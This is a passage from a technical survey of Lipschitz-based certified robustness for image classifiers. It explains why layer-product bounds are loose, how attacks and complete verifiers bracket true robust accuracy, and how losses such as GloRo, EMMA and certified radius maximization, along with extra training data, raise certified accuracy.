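The input $(3, 1)$ has logits of 0.3 and 0.1, so its margin is 0.2. The layer product gives it a certified radius of $0.2/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$, while the Lipschitz constant of 0.1 gives 1.41. The decision boundary is the line where the two coordinates are equal, which is $(3-1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the input. The smaller constant therefore gives the exact distance, and the layer product understates it by a factor of ten.

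The error grows with depth. Stacking three such pairs leaves the layer product at 1 but lowers the smallest valid constant to 0.001. If both layers were equal to $A$, however, the product would be exact, because the first coordinate would pass through both at full size. So no fixed correction factor can make the layer product exact for every network. The error does not arise when the matrices are orthogonal.

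### One constant for every input and direction

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold where the scores change fastest, and the condition applies that constant to every input. An input can therefore fail the condition and still be safe, because the scores may change more slowly around it. The local certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko partly avoids this problem by bounding how fast the scores change only near the input.

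A global constant also gives the same bound for all perturbations of the same size, but some directions affect the scores much more than others. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* measured the effects of six mild alterations, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation. Raising the brightness of CIFAR-10 images by a tenth moved them by an average $\ell_2$ distance of 19.1 and changed 2.8% of the predictions of four convolutional networks. JPEG compression moved the images by only 9.3 but changed 21.7% of the predictions. A certificate based on $\ell_2$ size must allow for about twice as much score movement from the brightness change as from the compression, although the compression changed far more predictions.

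### Score changes that miss the runner-up

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ in the condition covers the case in which the winning logit falls, one rival rises by the same amount and no other logit moves. Most other changes to the logits do less harm. If all the logits rise together, the gaps don't change. If the logit vector of a ten-class network moves by 1 in a random direction, the gap between the winner and a given rival typically changes by about 0.45, and it widens half the time. The condition still has to allow for a loss of 1.41, because $L$ alone does not rule it out. Pairwise constants remove some of this slack.

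Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, study networks that assign a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. They point out that their bound allows for every shift of the output up to size $L\varepsilon$, although a real perturbation can produce only some of these shifts. A tighter bound would require working out which shifts are possible near each image, and they accept a looser bound to keep the calculation fast.

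Segmentation also shows that many decisions can be safe even when each one fails the condition individually. Suppose an image has 16,384 pixels, each with a certified $\ell_2$ radius of 0.05, and the budget is 0.1, so every pixel fails. Changing one pixel's class requires that pixel's logits to move by at least $0.05L$. The squares of these movements, summed over all pixels, can't exceed $(0.1L)^2$, so a perturbation of size 0.1 can change at most $0.1^2/0.05^2 = 4$ pixels, and at least 16,380 keep their class. An attacker may be able to choose which four change, so no single pixel has a certificate.

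Massena and colleagues use this calculation to bound the share of correctly classified pixels under the worst perturbation. They sort the pixels by radius and add up the squared radii, smallest first, until the total exceeds $\varepsilon^2$. On street scenes of 1024 by 1024 pixels, their network keeps at least 81.8% of pixels correct at a budget of 0.1, on average over the test set. The calculation takes about 0.1 seconds per image.

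### Are Lipschitz certificates inherently weak?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that layer products cannot give ReLU networks strong certificates, even with training. Their main example is $|x|$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every ReLU network that computes it has a layer product of at least 2.

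Their proof adds up all the changes in the slope of the network's output along a line through the input space, plus the absolute slope at each end. For a straight line of slope 1, the total is $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$. A ReLU cannot increase this total, and a layer can multiply it by at most its $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a network with a layer product of $k$ has a total of at most $2k$. The function $|x|$ changes slope from −1 to 1, which gives $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$, so $k$ is at least 2. A sine wave also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each full wave adds 4 to the total. A network that reproduces ten waves needs a layer product of at least 20, so its certified radii are at least 20 times smaller than the true Lipschitz constant would give.

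Experiments on MNIST agreed with the theory. Huster and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer and a penalty on the layer product. Strengthening the penalty at first enlarged the region they could certify, but beyond some point it only reduced ordinary accuracy. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the network was unable to represent a better function, rather than that it had memorised its data.

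"Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples" first shows that if inputs of different classes are always more than $c$ apart, a score with a Lipschitz constant of $2/c$ can classify every input correctly with a certified radius of $c/2$. The score is 1 or −1 at each data point, depending on its class, and changes linearly to 0 at a distance of $c/2$. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 in $\ell_2$ distance from the nearest image of another class. For those images a radius of 2.29 is possible in principle, over five times the budget of 108/255. Huster and colleagues note that this function would probably do badly on new images, but it shows that the obstacle to certification is how people compute the constant and the networks they compute it for.

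For a network with one hidden layer, a tighter bound comes from taking the largest norm of the combined layers over all patterns of units being on or off, instead of multiplying the two layers' norms. For the usual two-unit network for $|x|$, the combined slope is 1, −1 or 0, so the bound is exactly 1. The bound can still be too large, because it includes patterns that no input produces. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x-1) - \text{ReLU}(-x-1)$ has a slope of 1 or 0 everywhere, but the bound is 2 because it includes the pattern with both units on, which would require $x$ to be above 1 and below −1 at once.

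Huster and colleagues extend their limit to the $\ell_2$ norm by stating that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its $\ell_\infty$ norm. This is false in general, since a matrix consisting of a single column of two ones has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of 1.41. A different form of the objection still holds, because the tutorial by Brau and colleagues cites a proof that ReLU networks with norm-constrained layers cannot represent $|x|$ without shrinking some gradients.

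Later designs addressed the objection for the $\ell_2$ norm by replacing ReLU with activations such as MaxMin, or by adding skip connections. Hu and colleagues list SOC-20, an orthogonal network from 2021, at 62.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 36/255. Their own LipNeXt reaches 73.2% without training on generated images.

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the problem affects every norm-constrained network whose activations act on one number at a time, including ReLU networks. Suppose a classifier must answer "yes" only if all of its $d$ inputs are 1. If its score is linear with an $\ell_\infty$ constant of 1, the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than $1/d$. Switching that input from 1 to 0 changes the right answer but moves the score by at most $1/d$. The threshold must lie between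 the two scores, so one of them is within $1/(2d)$ of it. With 100 inputs, the certified radius at that point is at most 0.005.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds for networks of any depth on some data set of zeros and ones, even though other classifiers can have a radius of 0.5. One of these outputs the smallest input. Its $\ell_\infty$ constant is 1, and on zeros and ones it returns 1 if all inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 gives it the full radius. The limit therefore does not apply to networks that can sort many numbers or find the largest of them. MaxMin compares only two numbers at a time, so for some of these functions the number of layers has to grow in proportion to $d$.

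### Scores that equal the distance to the boundary

Another reply to the objection is to look for scores that make the certificate exact. *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) defines a *signed-distance classifier* as one in which the gap between any two logits equals the distance to the boundary between those two classes, with a sign showing the side. The margin is then the exact distance at which the decision changes, so if an input fails the condition, some point within the budget has a different class or a tie.

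For a two-class score $f$, the nearest point on the boundary is $x - f(x)\nabla f(x)$, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient. For example, the score $\|x\|_2 - 1$ separates the inside of a circle of radius 1 from the outside. At $(3, 4)$ the score is 4 and the gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the nearest boundary point is $(3, 4) - 4(0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8)$, at distance 4 from $(3, 4)$.

A signed distance has a gradient of length 1 wherever the gradient exists. The paper proves a partial converse, that a smooth score with unit gradient around its boundary equals the signed distance in some region around that boundary. Only linear scores are smooth with unit gradient over the whole space, so a useful classifier cannot meet this condition everywhere. The proposed network therefore has a unit gradient almost everywhere, with kinks where its activations change slope. Its internal layers are orthogonal,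 and its last layer can use orthogonal rows of length $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the difference between any two rows has length 1.

Unit gradients remove the slack caused by shallow slopes, but the margin may still be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary, because the score can fall and then rise again at a kink. For example, the score $0.5 + \big||x| - 0.5\big|$ has slope 1 or −1 wherever it has a slope, and it equals 1 at $x = 0$, which gives a valid certified radius of 1. The score never reaches 0, however, so the decision never changes and the true distance is infinite.

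### Bracketing the true figure with attacks

A tester can measure the total slack without knowing its sources. *True robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout the budget. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, state the relation that makes it possible to bound this share:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

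A sound certificate never certifies an input whose classification an attacker could change within the budget, and an attack never succeeds on an input whose classification is stable within it. The certified fraction, the stable fraction and the fraction on which the attack fails are comparable only if they refer to the same network, test set, norm and budget.

A stronger attack gives a tighter upper limit. A common choice is AutoAttack, which *LipShiFT* (2025), a paper on a Lipschitz-bounded image network, describes as a set of four attacks. Two follow the gradient and choose their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest harmful perturbation, and one uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correct under attack only if all four fail. *LipShiFT* reports accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 36/255 and remarks that very few papers report it for Tiny-ImageNet.

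*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for its networks. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, compares these figures for several earlier training methods on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
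|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| TAPS | 8/255 | 49.1% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |

The true robust accuracy of the IBP network lies between 35.3% and 35.4%, so better certificates could add at most 0.1 percentage points. For the SABR network at 2/255, they could add at most 3.2 points. These certificates do not come from Lipschitz constants. The narrow range for the IBP network also does not mean it is a good classifier, since it gets more than half of the unperturbed images wrong.

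BRONet's certified accuracy of 70.6% can exceed its 68.8% accuracy under attack because the certificate covers an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, while the attack uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 108/255, which covers all $\ell_\infty$ changes up to 1.95/255, BRONet's certified accuracy is 42.5%. Its true robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 2/255 therefore lies between roughly 42% and 69%. Much of this gap probably comes from converting between norms, because the $\ell_2$ ball that contains the $\ell_\infty$ box also contains many perturbations outside the box.

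A tester can also bound the slack in the certificate for a single input. If the certified radius is 0.14 and an attack's smallest successful perturbation has size 0.50, the distance to the decision boundary is between 0.14 and 0.50, so the certified radius is at most 3.6 times too small.

Massena and colleagues ran this kind of test for segmentation. They attacked 500 photographs of cats and dogs with three segmentation attacks, kept the most damaging result for each image and compared the remaining pixel accuracy with the certified accuracy. The gap widened as the budget grew. They attribute this partly to the bound, because the output shifts it allows for become harder to produce at larger budgets, and partly to the attacks, which may miss the worst perturbation. They add that larger budgets call for networks that give up more accuracy for robustness. The test cannot separate these causes,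 so the gap is only an upper limit on how far the certified accuracy falls below the true worst-case accuracy.

In another experiment, randomized smoothing was applied to the same Lipschitz network. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies per image to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound at a budget of 0.1, and was then about 2,000 times slower than the bound. This suggests that the Lipschitz bound leaves some robustness unproved, but the smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself.

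### Replacing the bound with measured movements

If worst-case bounds are too loose, a tester can measure how far the logits actually move. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* turns such measurements into a certificate with a *conformal* method. Such methods use a separate sample to set a threshold that new cases stay within with a chosen probability.

The procedure applies the six mild alterations to each of 1,000 calibration images, which need no labels. For each image it records $R$, $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest $\ell_2$ change in the logits under any of the six. To allow a failure probability of $\beta = 0.05$, it sorts the 1,000 values and takes the 951st smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. It then certifies a new image if the image's margin exceeds $\hat q$, which takes one forward pass to check.

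A certified image can change class only if its own $R$ is larger than its margin, and therefore larger than $\hat q$. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, this happens with a probability of at most 5%. The guarantee covers only the six alterations, not every perturbation of some size. It is also statistical, not worst-case, so a particular certified image may still change class under one of the six.

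The difference matters when someone searches for a harmful perturbation. In the paper, a standard gradient attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 changed 98% of the predictions of four networks trained directly on CIFAR-10. The conformal certificate does not protect against such an attack.

The guarantee held in all 84 runs, which used networks pretrained on ImageNet with a new last layer. At $\beta = 0.05$ the certificate covered 23.2% of images on average, but it covered only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks and 63.5% of images from STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, for the transformers. The paper attributes the high figure to the transformers' margins, which are large compared with the movements of their logits.

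The condition misses many safe inputs even when it uses measured movements of the logits. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the six alterations changed 9.8%, 2.8%, 6.1%, 2.5%, 9.1% and 21.7% of the predictions. These add up to 52%, so at least 48% of the images kept their class under all six, about 40 times as many as the certificate covered. Across all runs, 0.02% of images had a certificate and changed class, although the guarantee allowed 5%. The threshold has to allow for images whose logits move unusually far, and it assumes that every movement is directly toward a change of class.

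The paper separately bounds the probability that a given alteration changes an image's class, based on the image's margin. For the convolutional networks, the observed rate of class changes averaged 5.4%. A bound in the form of a Lipschitz certificate, which is 0 for margins above the largest movement in the calibration sample and 1 for margins below it, averaged 59.9%. Bounds based on the whole distribution of movements were much tighter, averaging 22.9%, or 26.8% with a correction that makes them valid for a finite sample, but they were still four to five times the observed rate.

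Coverage falls sharply when images are corrupted, for example by noise. A threshold calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of the corrupted ones. None of the certified images changed class, but the formal guarantee no longer applied because the corrupted images did not come from the same source as the calibration sample.

### Sending the remainder to a complete verifier

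For some inputs, the certificate fails but no attack succeeds. A *complete verifier* can determine whether these inputs are safe. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues defines it as a program that, given a network, an input and a budget, provides a counterexample whenever one exists. An incomplete verifier, such as a Lipschitz certificate, may return "unknown".

Programs such as α,β-CROWN combine quick bounds with *branch and bound*, which splits a hard problem into easier ones. Suppose the gap between two logits is $1 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the input is $x = 0$ and the budget is 0.8. Bounding each unit separately allows both to reach 0.8 at once, which gives a lower bound of −0.6 on the gap, so the proof fails. The verifier then checks $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$ separately. In each case one unit outputs 0 and the other is at most 0.8, so the gap is at least 0.2 and the decision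 is stable. At a budget of 1.2, the same split leads to the counterexample $x = 1.2$, where the gap is −0.2.

The number of cases to check can be very large. If the quick bounds leave 30 units that may be on or off, there can be over a billion combinations, although good bounds usually eliminate many at once. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses α,β-CROWN on networks with seven layers. Massena and colleagues note that even in the leading competition for verifiers, the segmentation networks all had fewer than a million parameters. A LipNeXt with hundreds of millions of parameters is far larger.

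It therefore makes sense to run the Lipschitz certificate first, then an attack, and the verifier only on images that neither settles. Suppose a network classifies 8,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, the certificate covers 6,000 of these and an attack succeeds on 1,700 of the rest. The true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 68%, with 800 images undecided. At a limit of five minutes per image, the verifier needs at most 67 hours for these, compared with 708 hours for all 8,500. If it proves 500 images stable, finds counterexamples for 100 and runs out of time on 200, the range narrows to 65–67%.

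Running a verifier on the uncertified inputs is worthwhile if the network is small, few inputs remain and a wrong rejection is expensive, for example when a person must review each uncertified input. The verifier also has to finish before the decision is due, so it suits a fixed list of inputs better than live traffic. If most of the test set is undecided, a smaller Lipschitz constant would help every input at once, while each verifier run settles only one.

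The norm also affects the choice. Many verifiers describe the permitted perturbations by linear constraints, which suit an $\ell_\infty$ box but not an $\ell_2$ ball. A tester with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can give the verifier the box in which every input number may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The box contains the ball, so a proof for the box also holds for the ball. But a counterexample in the box may lie outside the ball, at a distance of up to about $55\varepsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 image, and then it doesn't show whether the classifier's decision can change within the ball.

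When there are too many undecided inputs to verify them all, the tester can verify a random sample. If a verifier proves 70 of 100 randomly chosen undecided images stable, about 70% of all the undecided images are probably stable, with a 95% margin of error of nine percentage points. This estimate shows how pessimistic the certified accuracy is, but it does not certify any image outside the sample. For a few chosen inputs, the tester can also measure the distance to the decision boundary by repeating the verification at different perturbation budgets, halving the remaining range each time. Ten runs narrow a range from 0 to 1 down to about 0.001. The difference between the measured distance and the certified radius is the slack for that input, up to this small error.

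## Training a classifier so that more inputs are certified

Training can enlarge the certified radii of all inputs at once, whereas a verifier settles undecided inputs one at a time. The radius is $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$, so training has to increase the margins relative to $L$.

Ordinary training can lower its loss without certifying more inputs. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. For the logits 3.1, 1.9 and 1.6, with the first class correct, the loss is 0.42. Multiplying all the logits by ten lowers it to about 0.000006, but the Lipschitz bound $L$ also grows tenfold, so the certified radius stays the same. Fazlyab and colleagues list an ordinarily trained eight-layer network that classifies 87.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a certified accuracy of 0% at a budget of 36/255.

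Building the network to be 1-Lipschitz removes the gain from scaling but does not ensure wide margins. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins gives correct certificates with radii close to zero.

If two images with different predicted classes are a distance $d$ apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than $d$, because no point can have both labels. Increasing one radius may therefore reduce another, and the losses below differ mainly in which inputs they favour.

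### Requiring a margin

Let $M(x)$ be the margin measured from the correct class $y$, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. The *hinge loss* is the amount by which this margin falls short of the certification limit:

$$\max\{0,\ \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon - M(x)\}.$$

With $L = 1$ and the logits above, the margin is 1.2. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the limit is 0.71 and the loss is 0. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit is 1.41 and the loss is 0.21.

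This works only if $L$ is fixed. If training can change $L$, it can shrink all the logits towards zero, which sends the limit, the margin and the loss to zero without certifying anything. The hinge loss also stops widening a margin once that margin reaches the limit, which leaves no extra margin for new images.

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a smooth alternative. It subtracts an offset $a$, usually $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$, from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. The network then has to win by more than the offset to get a low loss. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature $t$, which gives

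$$\ell(x) = t \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} \exp\frac{F_j(x) - F_y(x) + a}{t}\Big).$$

As $t$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the hinge loss. At higher temperatures, training keeps widening margins that already exceed the limit. In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a small increase in the correct logit lowers the loss by 0.52 times that increase if $t = 1$, and by 0.15 times if $t = 0.25$. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large budgets but lowers ordinary accuracy.

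### An extra class for uncertified inputs

GloRo, the method of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, treats certification as classification by adding a class, ⊥, for "not certified". With a global Lipschitz constant $L$, the score of ⊥ is the runner-up's logit plus $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$. An input is certified if another class scores higher than ⊥.

For the logits 3.1, 1.9 and 1.6 with $L = 1$, the extra class scores $1.9 + 0.71 = 2.61$ at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. This is below 3.1, so the input is certified. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the extra class scores $1.9 + 1.41 = 3.31$, which is above 3.1, so the input is not certified.

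Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the outputs, including ⊥, which is never the correct answer. An input therefore has a low loss only if the network classifies it correctly and scores the correct class well above ⊥. The table compares the losses for the example.

| Loss | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ (certified) | $\varepsilon = 1$ (not certified) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.42 | 0.42 |
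| Hinge | 0 | 0.21 |
| Offset, $t = 1$ | 0.72 | 1.15 |
| Offset, $t = 0.25$ | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| GloRo | 0.76 | 1.02 |

GloRo recomputes the Lipschitz bound from the weights during training and includes it in the loss, so the network doesn't need to be 1-Lipschitz. Training can certify an input either by widening its margin or by lowering $L$. Scaling up the logits no longer hides a failure to certify. Multiplying them by ten raises the extra class's score at $\varepsilon = 1$ to 33.1, which is still above the top class's 31, and the loss rises from 1.02 to 2.25.

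In the paper, a second version of the loss gave better certified accuracy. It is the original network's ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty for how much the extra class changes the predicted probabilities. A weight on the penalty sets the balance between correct predictions and certified ones.

### Offsets that depend on the input

Applying the same offset to every rival class wastes training effort when there are many classes. Suppose an ImageNet classifier with $L = 1$ gives the correct class a lead of 5 over each of the other 999. The input is certified far beyond a budget of 1, which requires a lead of only 1.41. The small contributions of the 999 rivals still add up in the loss, and the offset raises it from 2.0 to 3.4, so training effort goes to an input that is already certified.

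EMMA, a loss from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), sets a separate offset for each class based on the runner-up for the current input. Brau and colleagues explain that this requires a large radius against the class that is close, instead of against every class. LipNeXt also trains with EMMA.

The 2025 paper on BRONet introduced *logit annealing*, which reduces the effect on training of inputs whose margins are already well above the target. At a budget of 0.14, widening one image's radius from 1.0 to 1.1 does not certify any more images, and it may use capacity that could have raised another image's radius from 0.13 to the budget. The method is meant to move capacity from the easy images to the many with radii near the budget.

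### Maximizing the certified radius

Fazlyab and colleagues put the radius itself into the loss. Their method, certified radius maximization, uses the pairwise radius, the smallest ratio of a lead to its pairwise constant. A plain minimum depends on only one rival at a time, so they replace it with a smooth version:

$$\underline{R}_t(x) = -\frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{j \ne y} \exp\Big(-t\,\frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{L_{yj}}\Big).$$

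Every rival contributes to this value, and it never exceeds the pairwise radius. In the earlier example, the ratios 1.5 and 1.2 gave a radius of 1.2, and the smooth version with $t = 5$ gives 1.16. For $K$ classes the difference can be as large as $\log(K-1)/t$, which is 0.44 for ten classes and $t = 5$, about three times the CIFAR-10 budget of 36/255. The smooth radius is therefore useful for training, but the certificate has to use the exact one.

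The loss is the cross-entropy minus $\lambda$ times the smooth radius. The second term applies only to correctly classified inputs whose exact radius is at most a cap $r_0$. Like logit annealing, the cap stops training from enlarging radii that are already large enough.

Because the pairwise constants are part of the loss, a loose bound on them distorts the training. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore developed a tighter bound. They write $\text{ReLU}(z)$ as $z/2 + |z|/2$. The linear half passes straight through, so the weight matrices on either side of it can be multiplied together before taking the norm, and opposing weights can cancel. For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices $W_0$ and $W_1$, this gives

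$$L \le \tfrac12\|W_1 W_0\|_2 + \tfrac12\|W_1\|_2\|W_0\|_2.$$

In the two-unit network for $|x|$, the weight matrices $W_0$ and $W_1$ both have norm $\sqrt{2}$, and $W_1 W_0 = 0$. The new bound is exactly 1, while the product of the layer norms is 2. For one MNIST network trained to maximize the certified radius, the layer product certifies barely 1% of the test images at a budget of 1.58, and the new bound gives a certified accuracy of 63.4%.

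### Separating the loss from the bound

A new training method often comes with a new network or a new Lipschitz bound, so a higher certified accuracy may not be due to the loss. Fazlyab and colleagues separated some of these effects by training the same CIFAR-10 network design in nine ways. Each entry gives the certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, with the ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Constant for each pair of classes | New bound, smooth radius | New bound, exact radius | Layer product, smooth radius |
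|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise constant | 64.2% (74.8%) | 62.6% (78.3%) | 54.7% (62.3%) |
| Sum of the two logits' constants | 56.5% (64.7%) | 59.3% (77.4%) | 50.3% (58.5%) |
| $\sqrt{2}$ times the global constant | 63.2% (74.0%) | 61.8% (77.6%) | 53.8% (61.6%) |

Replacing the layer product with the new bound raised certified accuracy by 9.5 points and ordinary accuracy by 12.5 points in the first row. The smooth radius added only 1.5 points of certified accuracy over the exact one and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points. The exact-radius runs also used a different penalty function, which had worked better with them, so even this comparison changes both the radius and the penalty function.

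Training against the layer product made the network less accurate as well as harder to certify. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained this way, the two bounds were close together, so most of the looseness had disappeared. But training achieved this by changing the weights, and ordinary accuracy was only 62.3%.

The comparison with GloRo also suggests that the bound matters more than the loss. On the same network design, the paper's table gives GloRo 58.4% certified accuracy and 77.0% ordinary accuracy, against 64.2% and 74.8% for the new method. But GloRo used the layer product, a looser bound, and with that bound the new loss reached 54.7% certified accuracy. These runs don't show that maximizing the radius is a better objective than GloRo's, although the new loss's settings might have needed retuning for that bound.

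Results on other data sets are mixed. On MNIST at a budget of 1.58, the new method reaches 63.4%, which Fazlyab and colleagues claim is 7.5 points above earlier work. They list GloRo at 50.1%, but the GloRo paper reports 63%, possibly for a different network. If the two figures are comparable, the methods are almost level. On Tiny-ImageNet the new method reaches 18.0%, against 22.4% for GloRo, although Fazlyab and colleagues describe their result as on par with the state of the art. With 200 classes there are 19,900 pairwise constants, and they used a cruder bound for the last layer to save time.

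All the ablations used a single random seed. The norms came from power iteration, so the certified figures also depend on whether it had converged.

### Choosing the training budget

The target radius used in training determines which test budgets benefit. Fazlyab and colleagues varied only the cap $r_0$ for the CIFAR-10 network. The certified accuracies are all for a test budget of 36/255, or about 0.14.

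| Cap $r_0$ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 75.7% | 63.5% |
| 0.2 | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| 0.3 | 71.4% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 66.8% | 61.0% |

The best cap is about 1.4 times the test budget. This also held on MNIST, where the best of the four caps tried was 2.2 for a budget of 1.58. A cap close to the test budget leaves little room for new images, whose margins are probably narrower than those of the training images. With a much larger cap, training keeps enlarging the radii of inputs that are already certified. Certified radii generally increased as the cap rose, so a larger cap can help at larger budgets even though it lowers certified accuracy at 36/255.

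Results vary less smoothly with the weight $\lambda$ on the radius. With $\lambda = 5$, the network had 82.9% ordinary accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, compared with 74.8% and 64.2% for $\lambda = 15$, and 67.3% and 59.7% for $\lambda = 50$. If the weight is too small, training settles on a network with a large Lipschitz constant. The $\lambda = 5$ network still had 73.6% accuracy under a gradient attack, slightly more than the 72.3% of the network with the highest certified accuracy, so testing only with attacks would not reveal that the certificates had failed.

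Starting the penalty too early or too late can also harm the result. Fazlyab and colleagues first trained with ordinary cross-entropy, for one pass through the MNIST training data or ten through the CIFAR-10 data. Without this phase, the network trained poorly or not at all. In some settings, a long initial phase prevented certified accuracy from rising later.

Training for a large budget lowers ordinary accuracy much more on ImageNet. The largest LipNeXt of Hu and colleagues lost 16 points of ordinary accuracy when trained for a budget of 1 instead of 36/255. LiResNet, an earlier and much smaller network, lost almost 27 points, falling from 45.6% to 18.8%.

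### Adding training data

Training with generated images has helped networks other than LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10, it raised the certified accuracy of a BRONet with 68 million parameters by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255, and its ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points. Hu and colleagues also list results for networks trained this way with seven kinds of Lipschitz layer, including BRONet's. Across the seven, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranges only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

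Extra generated images seem to help most where real ones are scarce. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, BRONet gained 8.9 points at 36/255. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, a slightly larger BRONet gained 3.1 points. The networks and the generated sets also differed, so the number of real images may not explain the whole difference.

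Brau and colleagues cite three studies in which more training images raised certified accuracy. *A recipe for improved certifiable robustness* (2024) found gains of up to 8 points with generated images. LipNeXt uses the same images. Altstidl and colleagues found in 2024 that certified accuracy kept rising as they added generated images. Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that, on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

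At that rate, every 10 additional points take four times as many images. Starting from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a gain of 10 points would take 200,000 images, 20 points would take 800,000, and 40 points would take 12.8 million. The rule must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and Brau and colleagues doubt that developers can scale up the data indefinitely.

The amount of training data also affects how large a network is worth training. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt had lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to *robust overfitting*, in which the margins become wide on the training images but not on new ones. With generated images, their largest CIFAR-10 network had the highest certified accuracy at all three perturbation budgets.

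### Whether the lost accuracy is unavoidable

Certified networks usually classify fewer clean images correctly than ordinary networks do. This may be unavoidable, or it may come from networks and training sets that are too small.

Suppose two inputs of different classes are a distance $d$ apart. If $d > 2\varepsilon$, a classifier can get both right and certify both at radius $\varepsilon$. If $d$ is between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, it can still get both right but can certify only one. Certifying one forces a mistake on the other only if $d \le \varepsilon$, because the certified region then contains both.

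CIFAR-10 seems to be far from that case, since the distances between classes that Huster and colleagues measured are mostly over ten times the largest usual budget. Using a global Lipschitz constant does not create a conflict either. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* proves that if a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of inputs, another classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all with one global constant. The second classifier's score grows steadily with distance from a boundary halfway between neighbouring inputs of different classes.

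The proof shows only that such a classifier exists. The paper adds that training may not find it, and that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants may still be a loose bound for a network computing it. Like the function that Huster and colleagues constructed, the classifier may also do badly on new images. Distances within a sample also don't show that such a classifier exists for all photographs, because two unseen photographs of different classes could be much closer together, and some images are ambiguous even to people.

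The experiments show a trade-off whenever the network design and the data are fixed. In Fazlyab and colleagues' tests, raising the cap from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 points, and even a network with two billion parameters loses accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 1. Neither result shows that the trade-off would remain with unlimited data and capacity.

More training data and wider networks can raise both ordinary and certified accuracy, which suggests that limited resources hold both back. Training with generated images improved both for BRONet on all three data sets. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, its ordinary accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and its certified accuracy at a budget of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

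However, widening the network did little to close the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy. The narrowest network certified 57% of its correct predictions and the widest 58%. Training on generated images helped more on CIFAR-10, where the share of correct predictions that BRONet certified at radius 108/255 rose from 52% to 63%. This suggests that extra width mainly made the network a better classifier, while extra data also helped it keep wide margins on new images.

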